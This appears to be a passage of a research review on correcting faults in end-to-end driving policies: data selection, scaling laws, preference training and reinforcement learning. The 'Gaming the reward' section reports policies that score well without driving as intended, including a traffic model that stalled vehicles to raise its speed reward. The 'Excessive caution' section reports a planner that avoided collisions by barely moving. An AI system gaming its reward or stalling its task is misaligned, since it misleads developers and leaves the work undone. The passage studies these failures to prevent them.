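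Selecting data also reduced the number of scenes in which the models got worse. DiffusionDrive scored lower than its real-only version in 32.2% of navtest scenes with all the synthetic data added, but in only 11.6% with the quarter that PAD selected. For MeanFuser, the share fell from 51.0% to 13.4%. This could matter more to a developer than the average score, because each of those scenes is a possible regression. However, all the candidates were synthetic and every test used the same benchmark family, so it is still unknown whether PAD can find the harmful examples in a fleet's real recordings.

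### What a filter throws away

A filter that keeps only good driving also removes examples of how to recover from bad driving. Suppose a driver drifts over the lane marking, notices and steers back. A grader looking for excellent driving would reject the clip. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) notes that recoveries are already scarce in expert driving data.

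The developer can avoid this loss by grading individual frames instead of whole clips. In the behaviour-cloning formula, the frames in which the car drifts out get a weight of zero, and the frames in which it returns keep a weight of one. The policy then learns the correction without learning the drift. This takes more labelling, and somebody has to decide where the mistake ends.

Filters also make hard scenes rarer, because people handle them badly more often. If 10% of scenes are hard, and graders accept 30% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones, hard scenes fall to 3.6% of what remains. The policy would then need about eight times as many training steps to learn them in the simple model of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, where the training needed grows with the square of rarity. The developer can restore the balance by giving the accepted hard scenes more weight, but this has the side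 effects already described.

A strict filter may also leave too little data. According to the Isaacson passage that Greenspun quotes, Tesla's network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips.

### Removing an example's influence after training

All of these changes take effect only when the developer trains the model again. Machine unlearning tries to avoid full retraining. *TrajDeleter* (2024), which removes the influence of recorded trajectories from reinforcement-learning agents, defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had trained only on the remaining data. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy laws that let people ask companies to erase their data.

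As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a demonstration of unlearning for a driving policy. The nearest work in transport, *Machine Unlearning of Traffic State Estimation and Prediction* (2025), concerns a classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks by their GPS traces and a network that reconstructs traffic speeds.

*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) compares an edited policy with one retrained without the unwanted demonstrations, and finds that changing a policy's behaviour and erasing the data's influence don't always go together. A test of a fix for rolling stops would therefore have to show that the car stops. Traces of the old recordings do no harm if it does. Erasing the recordings might not be enough, since a policy could also learn to roll from the way people drive at yield signs.

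Editing the network directly can disrupt skills closely tied to the behaviour being changed. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for internal features linked to a robot's unreliable behaviour and trains the policy to suppress them, but warns of this risk. In a car, the features behind a rolling stop might also help it creep forward for a better view at a blind junction.

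A safer shortcut is to resume training from a copy of the network saved before the unwanted data was introduced, this time leaving that data out. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) uses this method to remove one person's corrections from a robot that learns from several people. Deleting one person's corrections still leaves their indirect effects in the dataset, a problem that also applies to takeover data. One supervisor's corrections change how the policy drives, and therefore which situations the other supervisors later correct. For rolling stops, going back to a saved copy would save little training, because people roll through stop signs in ordinary driving and the examples are likely to be in the data from the first day.

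## Does adding data or curating it correct more for the same effort?

Editing a dataset takes labelling, extra training runs and engineers' time. A developer could put the same effort into recording more driving and hope that the larger dataset also corrects the fault. How much that would help depends on how fast driving policies improve with more training data.

### How error falls as data grows

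In many neural networks, error follows a power law, often with a floor:

$$E(D) = E_\infty + kD^{-\alpha}$$

Here $D$ is the amount of training data, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the error falls. The floor $E_\infty$ is the error that remains however much data the developer adds. If the floor is zero, halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained an end-to-end system on sets of 10,000 to 4 million recorded demonstrations, the largest totalling about 30,000 hours. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188. Their fitted curve has no minimum error, and by that fit halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

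In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of NVIDIA's recordings. Their exponent was steeper, at about 0.4, but the floor was 54% of the 16-hour error, so on that curve no amount of data would halve that error. They estimate that a 1% improvement on the 8,192-hour policy would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 and a 5% improvement 273,000. These estimates are probably too low, because a curve fitted to the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would reach the error that actually took 8,192. But part of the floor comes from the network, since one with a larger image encoder reached the same error with about 3,000 hours.

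In the largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers to train 84 models of 900,000 to 118 million parameters. The models predicted how road users would move from a processed description of the scene instead of camera images. Their loss fell as a power law in the training compute $C$, again with a floor. The best model size grew as $C^{0.63}$ and the best number of training examples as $C^{0.44}$, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.3 times larger and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents show how to divide compute between model size and data, but not how much data would halve the error.

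Results for closed-loop driving differ between studies. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a simulated scenario as failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, and these failures became rarer as compute grew. Zheng and colleagues found no power law in closed loop, and their safety and comfort scores began to improve more slowly somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. In two motorway scenarios, Naumann and colleagues' policies left the road about once a kilometre, and training on more than 256 hours of data did not help.

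Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier work found a mismatch because it compared models of different designs. That cannot explain the motorway result, where the plateau appeared as a single design was trained on more data. Covariate shift is a more likely cause, and Naumann and colleagues cite it as part of the explanation. Their policies were also trained on real images but had to drive from simulated ones, a problem Waymo's models avoided.

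### What average error hides

Suppose a fault arises in one scene in 100,000, and the policy's error there is ten times the average. Removing the fault would lower the average error by about 0.01%, far too little to notice on any of these curves. The average could also fall by several per cent while the fault remained unchanged.

The NVIDIA data contain a milder example, in which about 92% of the driving was lane keeping. Adding two side cameras barely changed the overall error but lowered the error in turns and lane changes by 4% to 5%.

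Lowering the average error can make a fault worse when human drivers share it. At the stop sign where 30 of 100 drivers rolled through, a policy that rolls 20% of the time has a higher imitation loss than one that rolls 30% of the time. More recordings of the same drivers would therefore push the first policy's rate up to 30%.

### Mobileye's long-tail argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued in May 2026 that collecting more data is a very slow way to deal with rare situations. Their starting point, covered earlier, is that learning a situation with probability $p$ takes at least about $1/(dp^2)$ training steps, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the network's input. They then extend this from one situation to the whole long tail.

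They rank situations from most to least common and assume that the one at rank $i$ has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. If the policy has learned everything up to rank $i$, the situations it has not learned have a combined probability $\varepsilon$ of about $i^{1-\beta}$. Writing $p$ in terms of $\varepsilon$ gives

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

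where $T$ is the number of training steps. Take $\beta = 2$ and ignore constant factors. A policy that has learned the 100 most common situations still fails in about 1% of driving. To halve that, it has to learn 200 situations. The 200th is four times rarer than the 100th, so it needs 16 times as many steps. With $\beta = 1.25$, which gives a heavier tail, halving the failures takes 1,024 times as many steps.

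The second value of $\beta$ yields an exponent of 0.1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua choose it because, they say, the exponents measured for language models are below 0.1. They did not measure $\beta$ from driving data, and Zheng and colleagues found an exponent for driving that is nearly twice as large. With either exponent, nobody can collect enough data to cut the error a hundredfold, which would take $10^{20}$ times as much data with an exponent of 0.1 and about $4 \times 10^{10}$ times as much with 0.188. However, both figures extend a power law far beyond the range that anyone has tested, which in Zheng and colleagues' case was a 400-fold increase in data.

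The same formula shows why concentrating on a rare situation could help so much. If $d$ is 1,000 and the situation makes up one in a million training examples, the policy needs about a billion steps to learn it and sees it about 1,000 times. If the developer raises its share to one in 10,000, the policy needs only about 100,000 steps and ten examples of the situation. It needs fewer rare examples as well as less training time because fewer ordinary scenes disturb what the network has learned. The exact numbers apply only to the simple network in the proof.

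### Finding failures and fixing them separately

A developer has to know that the policy fails in a rare situation before concentrating on it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose separating the search for failures from the training that fixes them. Their example is a fallen motorcyclist in the road. If this happens with probability $p$, it adds only about $p$ to the average loss, so training does little to correct the failure even if the car fails every time.

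An older method called boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. A single wrong label can derail it, and it cannot go beyond the examples in the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace individual examples with named scenarios:

$$\min_\theta \max_s L_s(\theta)$$

In this formula, $L_s(\theta)$ is the average loss of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over many variations of one scenario $s$, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic". The search picks the scenario where this loss is highest, and training then lowers it. Averaging within the scenario limits the effect of any one mislabelled clip. But the formula doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur, so a developer would have to decide which rare failures are worth the effort.

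Mobileye's Meteor tool searches the company's recordings. It uses a vision-language model to describe every clip in about 120 words and score it for properties such as rarity and visibility. In one example, Meteor identified a possible weakness, that the driving system overlooked pedestrians whose legs or head were hidden, and searched for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs". When the recordings contain too few matches, a second tool, Genario, generates synthetic versions of the scene with different obstacles, road layouts, weather and light. Mobileye does not try to train against what it calls "black swan" events, combinations of conditions too unusual to recur.

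The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with developers who rely on a single end-to-end network. Its announcement of the two tools and the accompanying essays explain why the approach might work, but give no failure rates from before and after the tools were used.

### The case for scale

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more optimistic about adding data. It argues that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that larger and better datasets and models will improve performance. In the technical report behind it, however, Baniodeh and colleagues write that their experiments cover too small a range of compute to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

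The best argument for adding data is that nobody has to identify the fault first. Zheng and colleagues trained a policy without two of their 23 scenario types, passing an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn, and then tested it on both. With 50,000 demonstrations, the policy's error was clearly higher in these scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. The gap shrank quickly with more data, and the error in the highway scenario eventually fell below that of the comparison scenarios. The policy had seen fast driving and cars passing obstacles at low speed, and it could combine the two. The test was open-loop, but a search for known failures would not have produced the same benefit.

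Waymo combines scale with curation. It prefers a few large models to many small ones, so that data, rather than "brittle human priors", determines what matters, but it also uses the Critic to pick out poor driving for retraining. Thirumalai told Axios that even models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate. Baniodeh and colleagues note that uninteresting driving, such as going straight, dominates their data, and ask whether choosing harder scenes would let a model learn more from less data.

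### Equal amounts of data, chosen differently

A fair comparison must hold effort fixed. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines efficiency as planning performance divided by the labelling budget. Most experiments measure effort by the number of clips or scenes.

Zheng and colleagues kept the total at 2 million demonstrations and raised the number from two scenario types that the policy handled badly.

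| Scenario type | Demonstrations | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes at side roads | 4,972 → 7,218 → 21,836 | 0.788 → 0.711 → 0.529 |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 → 1,485 → 2,569 | 0.786 → 0.653 → 0.593 |

In the second row, 1,926 extra demonstrations cut the error by about a quarter. If that scenario followed the general power law, the same cut would take a dataset about 4.5 times as large, or 7 million more demonstrations. Each doubling of a scenario's own examples lowered its error by roughly 13% to 17%, not much more than the 12% from doubling the whole dataset. Targeting saves data because only a few hundred or a few thousand examples have to be doubled. But the results cover only those two scenario types, so they can't show whether performance got worse in the other 21.

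Developers can also select clips to improve driving overall. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested MOSAIC, a method that divides the available clips into groups, for example by city. It uses short trial runs to estimate how much the policy gains from each group and how soon the gains level off. It then repeatedly takes the next clip from the group with the largest estimated gain. The table gives scores on navtest after adding equal numbers of ten-second clips from two pools, OpenScene and the more carefully chosen Navtrain.

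| How the clips were chosen | OpenScene, 4,000 clips | Navtrain, 1,600 clips |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| At random | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Where the model was least certain | 73.5 | 87.8 |
| For variety (Coreset) | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| By group similarity (Chameleon) | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 90.2 |

MOSAIC needed less than a fifth as many OpenScene clips as random selection to reach the same score. On Navtrain, 2,400 clips chosen by MOSAIC matched the result of training on all 4,141. Its lead over random selection was smaller on Navtrain (1.6 points, compared with 3.9 on OpenScene), as one would expect if most of the dull driving had already been removed. Choosing the clips where the model was least certain did worse than random selection in both pools. The clip counts leave out the computing used for the trial runs, although Dimlioglu and colleagues argue that MOSAIC needs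 less computing overall when the budget is large.

### AutoScale: adjusting the mix after each test

AutoScale, from the carmaker Li Auto and universities in Hong Kong and Guangzhou, changes the mix of training data according to how the policy performs. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, kept about 85,000 real scenes fixed and chose synthetic ones from the collection that Tian and colleagues built:

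1. A network converts each scene into a list of numbers describing the road, the traffic and the car's movement, and the system sorts the scenes into 64 clusters.
2. The system trains a policy on the real scenes and scores it, cluster by cluster, on 20,000 synthetic scenes kept out of training.
3. It adds a fixed number of synthetic scenes that resemble those where the policy did badly, then retrains.
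4. From the scores so far, it estimates how each cluster's share of the data affects performance. It adjusts the best mix found so far, selects new scenes and retrains, up to a total of five rounds.

For the planner DiffusionDrive, the scores on navhard were as follows.

| Synthetic scenes added | Selection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27.5 |
| 50,000 | Uniform | 29.5 |
| 50,000 | Chameleon | 30.9 |
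| 50,000 | IWR, a retrieval method from robotics | 31.0 |
| 50,000 | AutoScale | 32.4 |
| 100,000 | AutoScale | 33.5 |
| 237,000 | All scenes with the rule-based planner's paths | 32.6 |

With 50,000 scenes, AutoScale nearly matched the result of adding 237,000. On navtest, the broader test, 100,000 selected scenes gave the same score as the larger set, 85.9 points, so selection reduced the data needed but did not produce better driving.

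AutoScale may not have saved effort either. With 50,000 scenes, it trains the policy six times, counting the first run on real data, and uses about 760,000 scenes in total. A single run on the real scenes and the 237,000 synthetic ones uses 322,000. If every run goes through its data equally often, AutoScale takes about 2.4 times as much training. The extra training could still be worthwhile for a company that retrains regularly anyway, or one for which new scenes are expensive.

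Broad data can also help more than clips of rare events at first. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with a public driving model that collided in 58.8% of simulated rare events. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories cut this to 11.1%, and adding clips of rare events cut it to between 0% and 5.6%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had about 18 scenes, so the second step may have prevented one or two collisions. The experiment also didn't test adding the same number of random clips instead, which would have been the most useful comparison.

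None of these experiments compares the cost of recording new driving with the cost of curating data a company already has. The equal-budget tests also don't measure a specific undesirable behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs, in closed loop.

### Which approach suits which cause

The evidence for targeted data is strongest when the policy has seen too few examples of a situation. If the existing recordings contain that situation, selecting or reweighting them is the first step that takes less effort, and PAD's advantage over a random quarter of the same pool supports this. Selection stops helping when the examples run out, as when MOSAIC ran out of Pittsburgh clips after about 3,700 selections. The developer then has to record or generate more, and should analyse the failures first, because video generated without that analysis did not change the collision rate in the CorrectAD experiments.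 Broad new data is the better choice for faults that nobody has identified yet.

If the human drivers in the recordings share the fault, the developer has to change the examples or their weights. This claim is based on how imitation works, not on a test comparing added and curated data for equal effort.

Correcting covariate shift requires data from situations that the policy itself gets into, and no selection method can find these in recordings that lack them. Naumann and colleagues recommend recovery examples or closed-loop training for the plateau they observed in motorway driving. Correcting reliance on a misleading cue requires examples in which the cue does not match the right action. More hours of the same driving can make this reliance worse, as when Codevilla and colleagues' cars more often failed to pull away after training on more data.

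Selecting data cannot resolve conflicts between a system's aims, because the selection depends on the score the developer chose. MOSAIC's score weights progress two and a half times as heavily as either of the two comfort measures, and different weights would have led it to pick different clips.

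## When does the training objective have to change?

A policy trained on recorded, generated, selected or reweighted examples still learns to predict what a driver did. That objective has to change when correcting a fault requires learning the consequences of bad driving, because recordings of good driving don't show them.

### What demonstrations leave out

Suppose a driver stopped exactly at a stop line, but the policy plans to stop a metre before or after it. Stopping a metre short is harmless, but stopping a metre past the line may put the car in a cyclist's path. An objective based on distance penalises both plans equally. One based on probability rewards the policy for giving the driver's path a high probability, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between harmless and dangerous paths. More recordings of correct stops don't help, because none of them shows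 a car overrunning the line.

The same gap affects comfort. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that two paths can be equally close to the human driver's even when one is smooth and the other involves hard braking for no reason.

A reward fills the gap with a number for each outcome, such as −1 for stopping past the line and −100 for a collision. A preference gives less information, only that one path is better than another, but it is easier to collect. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss for each pair:

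$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y^w$ is the preferred path in scene $s$, $y^l$ is the rejected path, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy, and $\sigma$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the update. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred path's probability to the rejected path's rises relative to the same ratio under the frozen copy. A pair doesn't record whether the rejected path was jerky or fatal, so the developer can express severity only by choosing or weighting the pairs.

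DriveDPO, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues review, scores paths on both safety and closeness to the human path, so an unsafe path can be rejected even if it looks human. It scores 90.0 on navtest but completes only 30.6% of Bench2Drive's closed-loop routes successfully. The earlier TakeAD experiment is better evidence for preference training, because there it improved a policy that had already learned to imitate the corrections.

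### Reinforcement learning on top of an imitated policy

Developers usually start reinforcement learning from a policy that can already drive, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is a drive by the new policy and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the choices the new policy makes. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new one often does things that the original almost never did.

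Most recent driving research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same scene. *ForSim* (2026) applies this kind of comparison in closed loop to train simulated road users. For a driving policy, the steps are:

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning and freeze a copy as the reference.
2. Let the policy drive several times from the same starting scene. Each action moves the car and changes what the policy receives next.
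3. Give each drive a reward.
4. Subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.
5. Make the choices in the positive drives more likely and those in the negative drives less likely. The version that Oh and Lee use also limits how much the policy gains from changing a choice's probability in one update, and subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence.
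6. Repeat with the updated policy.

If every drive in a group earns the same reward, step 4 produces only zeros and the policy learns nothing from the reward. A policy that stops fully at one stop sign in 200 will produce no full stop in 98% of groups of four drives. Yang and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning cannot improve behaviour that never appears in the sampled drives. A policy that never does the right thing needs demonstrations before reinforcement learning can help.

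### What β controls

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective has a simple form. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) derives it for a fixed limit on the divergence, and a penalty leads to the same form:

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy multiplies the original probability of each action $a$ by a factor that grows with the action's reward. Suppose the original policy stops fully in 70% of approaches and rolls through in 30%, and the reward is 1 for a full stop and 0 for a roll. With $\beta = 10$, the best policy still rolls through 28% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ the rate is 14%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it is 0.3%. The larger $\beta$ is, the less the reward changes the original driving, including its faults.

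The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ has the same effect as the weights in a reweighted dataset. It equals the earlier weight of 19,701 for each full stop when $\beta$ is about 0.1. A developer who can already label every recorded approach as a stop or a roll may therefore gain little from a reward. A reward helps more when the right action depends on what happens next, or when the policy encounters situations that are not in the recordings.

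### Lu and colleagues: adding a reward to 100,000 miles of driving

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo and its academic and Google partners, was the first large test of this combination on real driving data. It used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in them.

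The reward covered only safety. The policy lost points when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and lost more the closer it came. Lu and colleagues added the behaviour-cloning objective on the recorded data, instead of a penalty for diverging from a frozen policy. The weight on this objective plays much the same role as $\beta$. They trained in closed loop, although the other road users only replayed their recorded movements. Any collision or departure from the road counted as a failure.

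| Method | Training scenes | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | Hardest 10% | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Reward and imitation | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
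| Reward and imitation | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, the method combining imitation with a reward failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation trained on the same scenes. Both methods expose the policy to the results of its own mistakes during training, so the reward probably accounts for much of that difference. But over all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often and made more progress. The policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and drove only 71% as far as the human drivers.

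Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures from each method by type. The combined policy had 2 road departures and 8 clipping collisions, compared with 8 and 16 for closed-loop imitation. But 7 of its failures came from entering another lane badly, which the reward did not penalise, and closed-loop imitation had none. In another 15, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car had left its recorded path. A real driver might have braked, so the combined policy's measured failure rate may be too high.

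### Group-based training in 2026

Many recent projects apply GRPO to vision-language-action models and use a benchmark score as the reward. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested published models before and after this training. On navtest, a model plans once, for the next four seconds, and receives no new images, so the test is not closed-loop in the sense used here. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the models in 288 reconstructed difficult scenes, where they received new images and planned again every half second.

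In one method, a simulated controller steered the car along the plan, which smoothed out abrupt movements. In the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned.

| Model | navtest score | Closed loop with controller | Closed loop with playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (2B) | 86.3 → 90.5 | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

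Reinforcement learning improved all three models with the controller but made two of them much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive's road departures fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback. Under playback, most of its plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan set a speed about 2 metres per second higher, on average, than the previous plan had for the same moment, so the car kept going faster than planned.

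One possible explanation is that the controller hid flaws in the plans, so training never penalised them, but Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the cause. Playback is the less realistic test because a real car also has a controller. Still, a developer who changes the controller after training cannot assume the improvement will last. NoRD improved in both tests, perhaps because it picks from a fixed set of human-derived paths, though it also started from a lower score.

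*FIRE-VLA* (Dou, 2026) addresses groups in which every attempt is bad. GRPO can rank such attempts but may give little indication of what a good one looks like. When a group's rewards are both low and similar, the method therefore adds a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model that is also given the path the human driver went on to take. The student learns to match the teacher's answers. The teacher was used for about one group in ten.

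Dou compared this method with plain GRPO on 6,019 examples from 150 held-out nuScenes scenes, sampling four paths for each example. An example counted as a persistent failure if the rewards for its four paths were low and similar.

| Policy | Persistent failures | Average distance from human path | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 484 (8.0%) | 1.00 m | 0.557 |
| Plain GRPO | 784 (13.0%) | 1.85 m | 0.637 |
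| FIRE-VLA | 674 (11.2%) | 1.50 m | 0.616 |

FIRE-VLA had fewer persistent failures than plain GRPO, but both had more than the imitation policy they started from. Part of the increase may come from the definition, since a policy whose attempts become more alike will meet the "similar" condition more often. This can't explain the larger average distance. The test was open-loop and each method had only one training run, so it doesn't show whether FIRE-VLA drives more safely.

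The reward helps explain how the score could rise while the paths got worse. It was $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d^2$ is the mean squared distance in metres from the human path. Moving a path from 1 metre away to half a metre raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.8, while moving one from 10 metres away to 100 lowers it by only 0.01. Training can therefore increase the reward by improving ordinary paths slightly, even if a few become absurd. The divergence penalty might have discouraged such paths, but Dou had switched it off.

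### A badly chosen reward, worked through

A parked car can stay where it is, wait for a safe gap to join a busy road, or cut in. Suppose that over the next minute, staying parked makes no progress and has no collision risk, waiting for a gap makes 80% of the possible progress with a 1 in 10,000 risk, and cutting in makes 100% with a 1 in 500 risk. A collision subtracts 1,000 points and full progress adds $w$ points, so the expected reward is $w$ times the progress minus 1,000 times the risk.

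| Weight on progress, $w$ | Stay parked | Wait for a gap | Cut in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | −0.1 | −2 |
| 0.1 | **0** | −0.02 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | **0.7** | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.9 | **8** |

If the reward penalises only collisions, the best policy never leaves. If the reward also includes progress with weight $w$, the best policy waits for a gap when $w$ is between 0.125 and 9.5, and cuts in when $w$ is higher. A weight of 10 therefore produces unintended aggressive driving, because the extra 20% of progress is worth more than the added risk.

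The developer might then notice that the reward has no penalty for making other drivers brake. If cutting in forces someone to brake half the time, and the reward drops by 1 point each time, waiting again scores higher at $w = 10$. But this only raises the upper threshold from 9.5 to 12, and cutting in still scores higher above that. Somebody also has to choose how much each new term counts relative to the others.

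The divergence penalty limits the damage from a badly chosen reward. Suppose the imitated policy waits 94% of the time, cuts in 5% of the time and stays parked 1% of the time. With $w = 10$ and no penalty for forcing others to brake, the best policy cuts in 5.6% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$. With $w = 0$ and $\beta = 0.01$, it stays parked 99.6% of the time. However, a $\beta$ large enough to protect against a bad reward also weakens the effect of a good one.

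### Gaming the reward

A policy games its reward when it scores well without driving the way the developer intended. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to rewards from earlier driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them.

More recent rewards also have gaps. The navtest score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score measured, but one path in each pair went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres. The wrong-way paths scored almost exactly the same as the others. Reinforcement learning on this score raised ReCogDrive's total by 4.2 points, but its lane-keeping score fell from 86.0 to 80.2 and its plans zigzagged more. Training on the score doesn't always lead to this kind of gaming, since NoRD was trained on it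 too and improved on both measures.

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that an early version of a traffic model raised its speed reward by making most simulated vehicles stall. The researchers exposed this by also counting stalled vehicles and comparing simulated speeds with recorded ones.

Some researchers fix gaps in a metric before training on it. A benchmark based on human ratings scores a planned path only at three and five seconds, so a policy could plan badly between those points without being penalised. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores the path at every second during training. It also combines the raters' preferred paths instead of counting only the best match, so the policy can't gain by copying whichever is easiest.

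Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting each part of a score separately and using continuous measurements alongside pass-or-fail ones. They also warn that a better score can't correct flaws that the simulated controller removes before scoring. Yang and colleagues add that researchers usually tune the weights by hand, and that the total score can rise because one easy component improved.

### Excessive caution

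Collision counts alone can make a useless policy look good. Luo and colleagues also tested a planner called LAW in their hidden-pedestrian scenes. Before their corrections, it never hit the pedestrian, but it never got past safely because it covered only 4% of the normal distance. LAW learned by imitation, so this kind of caution can arise without a badly chosen reward. However, a reward for avoiding collisions would have favoured such caution.

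The simplest remedy is to reward progress. Lu and colleagues found that a small progress reward made their policy cover much more of the route without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse.

A developer can also set a minimum for progress instead of choosing another weight. During closed-loop training, Luo and colleagues accepted a new version of a model only if it kept at least 90% of the starting model's progress in matching scenes without a pedestrian. ReCogDrive's progress in those scenes rose from 79% to 95%, even though it also hit the pedestrian less often in the scenes with one. Luo and colleagues trained with an expert's answers instead of a reward, but the same rule could apply to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

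### Driving that people don't expect

Policies that learn only from one another can be safe among themselves and still surprise people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated road users with a reward of +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The resulting policies rushed and squeezed through narrow gaps. Part of the cause was discounting, a standard setting that implicitly rewards speed by making later rewards worth less.

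To correct the behaviour, the researchers penalised the driving policy for diverging from a behaviour-cloning policy trained on 30 minutes of human driving. They tested versions trained with and without the penalty in 10,000 held-out scenarios where the other road users replayed human movements.

| Measure | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions the policy caused | 2.1% | 0.7% |
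| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The penalty also made the cars take longer to arrive, keep larger gaps and yield more at junctions. With three hours of human data, the collision rate was 0.6%, so the first half hour provided most of the benefit. But the car left the road more often with the penalty, and the replayed traffic could not react to the car. In the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the policies with human data still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

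Penalising a policy for departing from a reference policy trained on human driving can bring back faults that human drivers share. Ordinary drivers often roll through stop signs, so the penalty discourages full stops. The developer could first correct the stops in the reference policy's data, or make the reward for stopping large enough to outweigh the penalty.

### The cost compared with a data fix

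Reinforcement learning needs fewer recordings but more simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues generated about 63 years of driving experience in 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. This took little computation because their network was small and received the positions of nearby road users and roads. A policy that drives from cameras needs a new set of images at every step, so each simulated hour takes much more computation.

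Scoring single plans against recordings let Dou train with only four consumer graphics processors and 4,800 sampled answers. But a policy trained this way cannot learn from the consequences of its own actions, and learning from them is one of the main reasons to use reinforcement learning.

Designing the reward also takes work. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play system that Cornelisse and colleagues discuss, needed nine individually tuned reward terms. After each change to the reward, a developer has to check for reward gaming, lost progress and new faults. A data fix keeps the imitation objective and doesn't require new weights to balance safety against speed.

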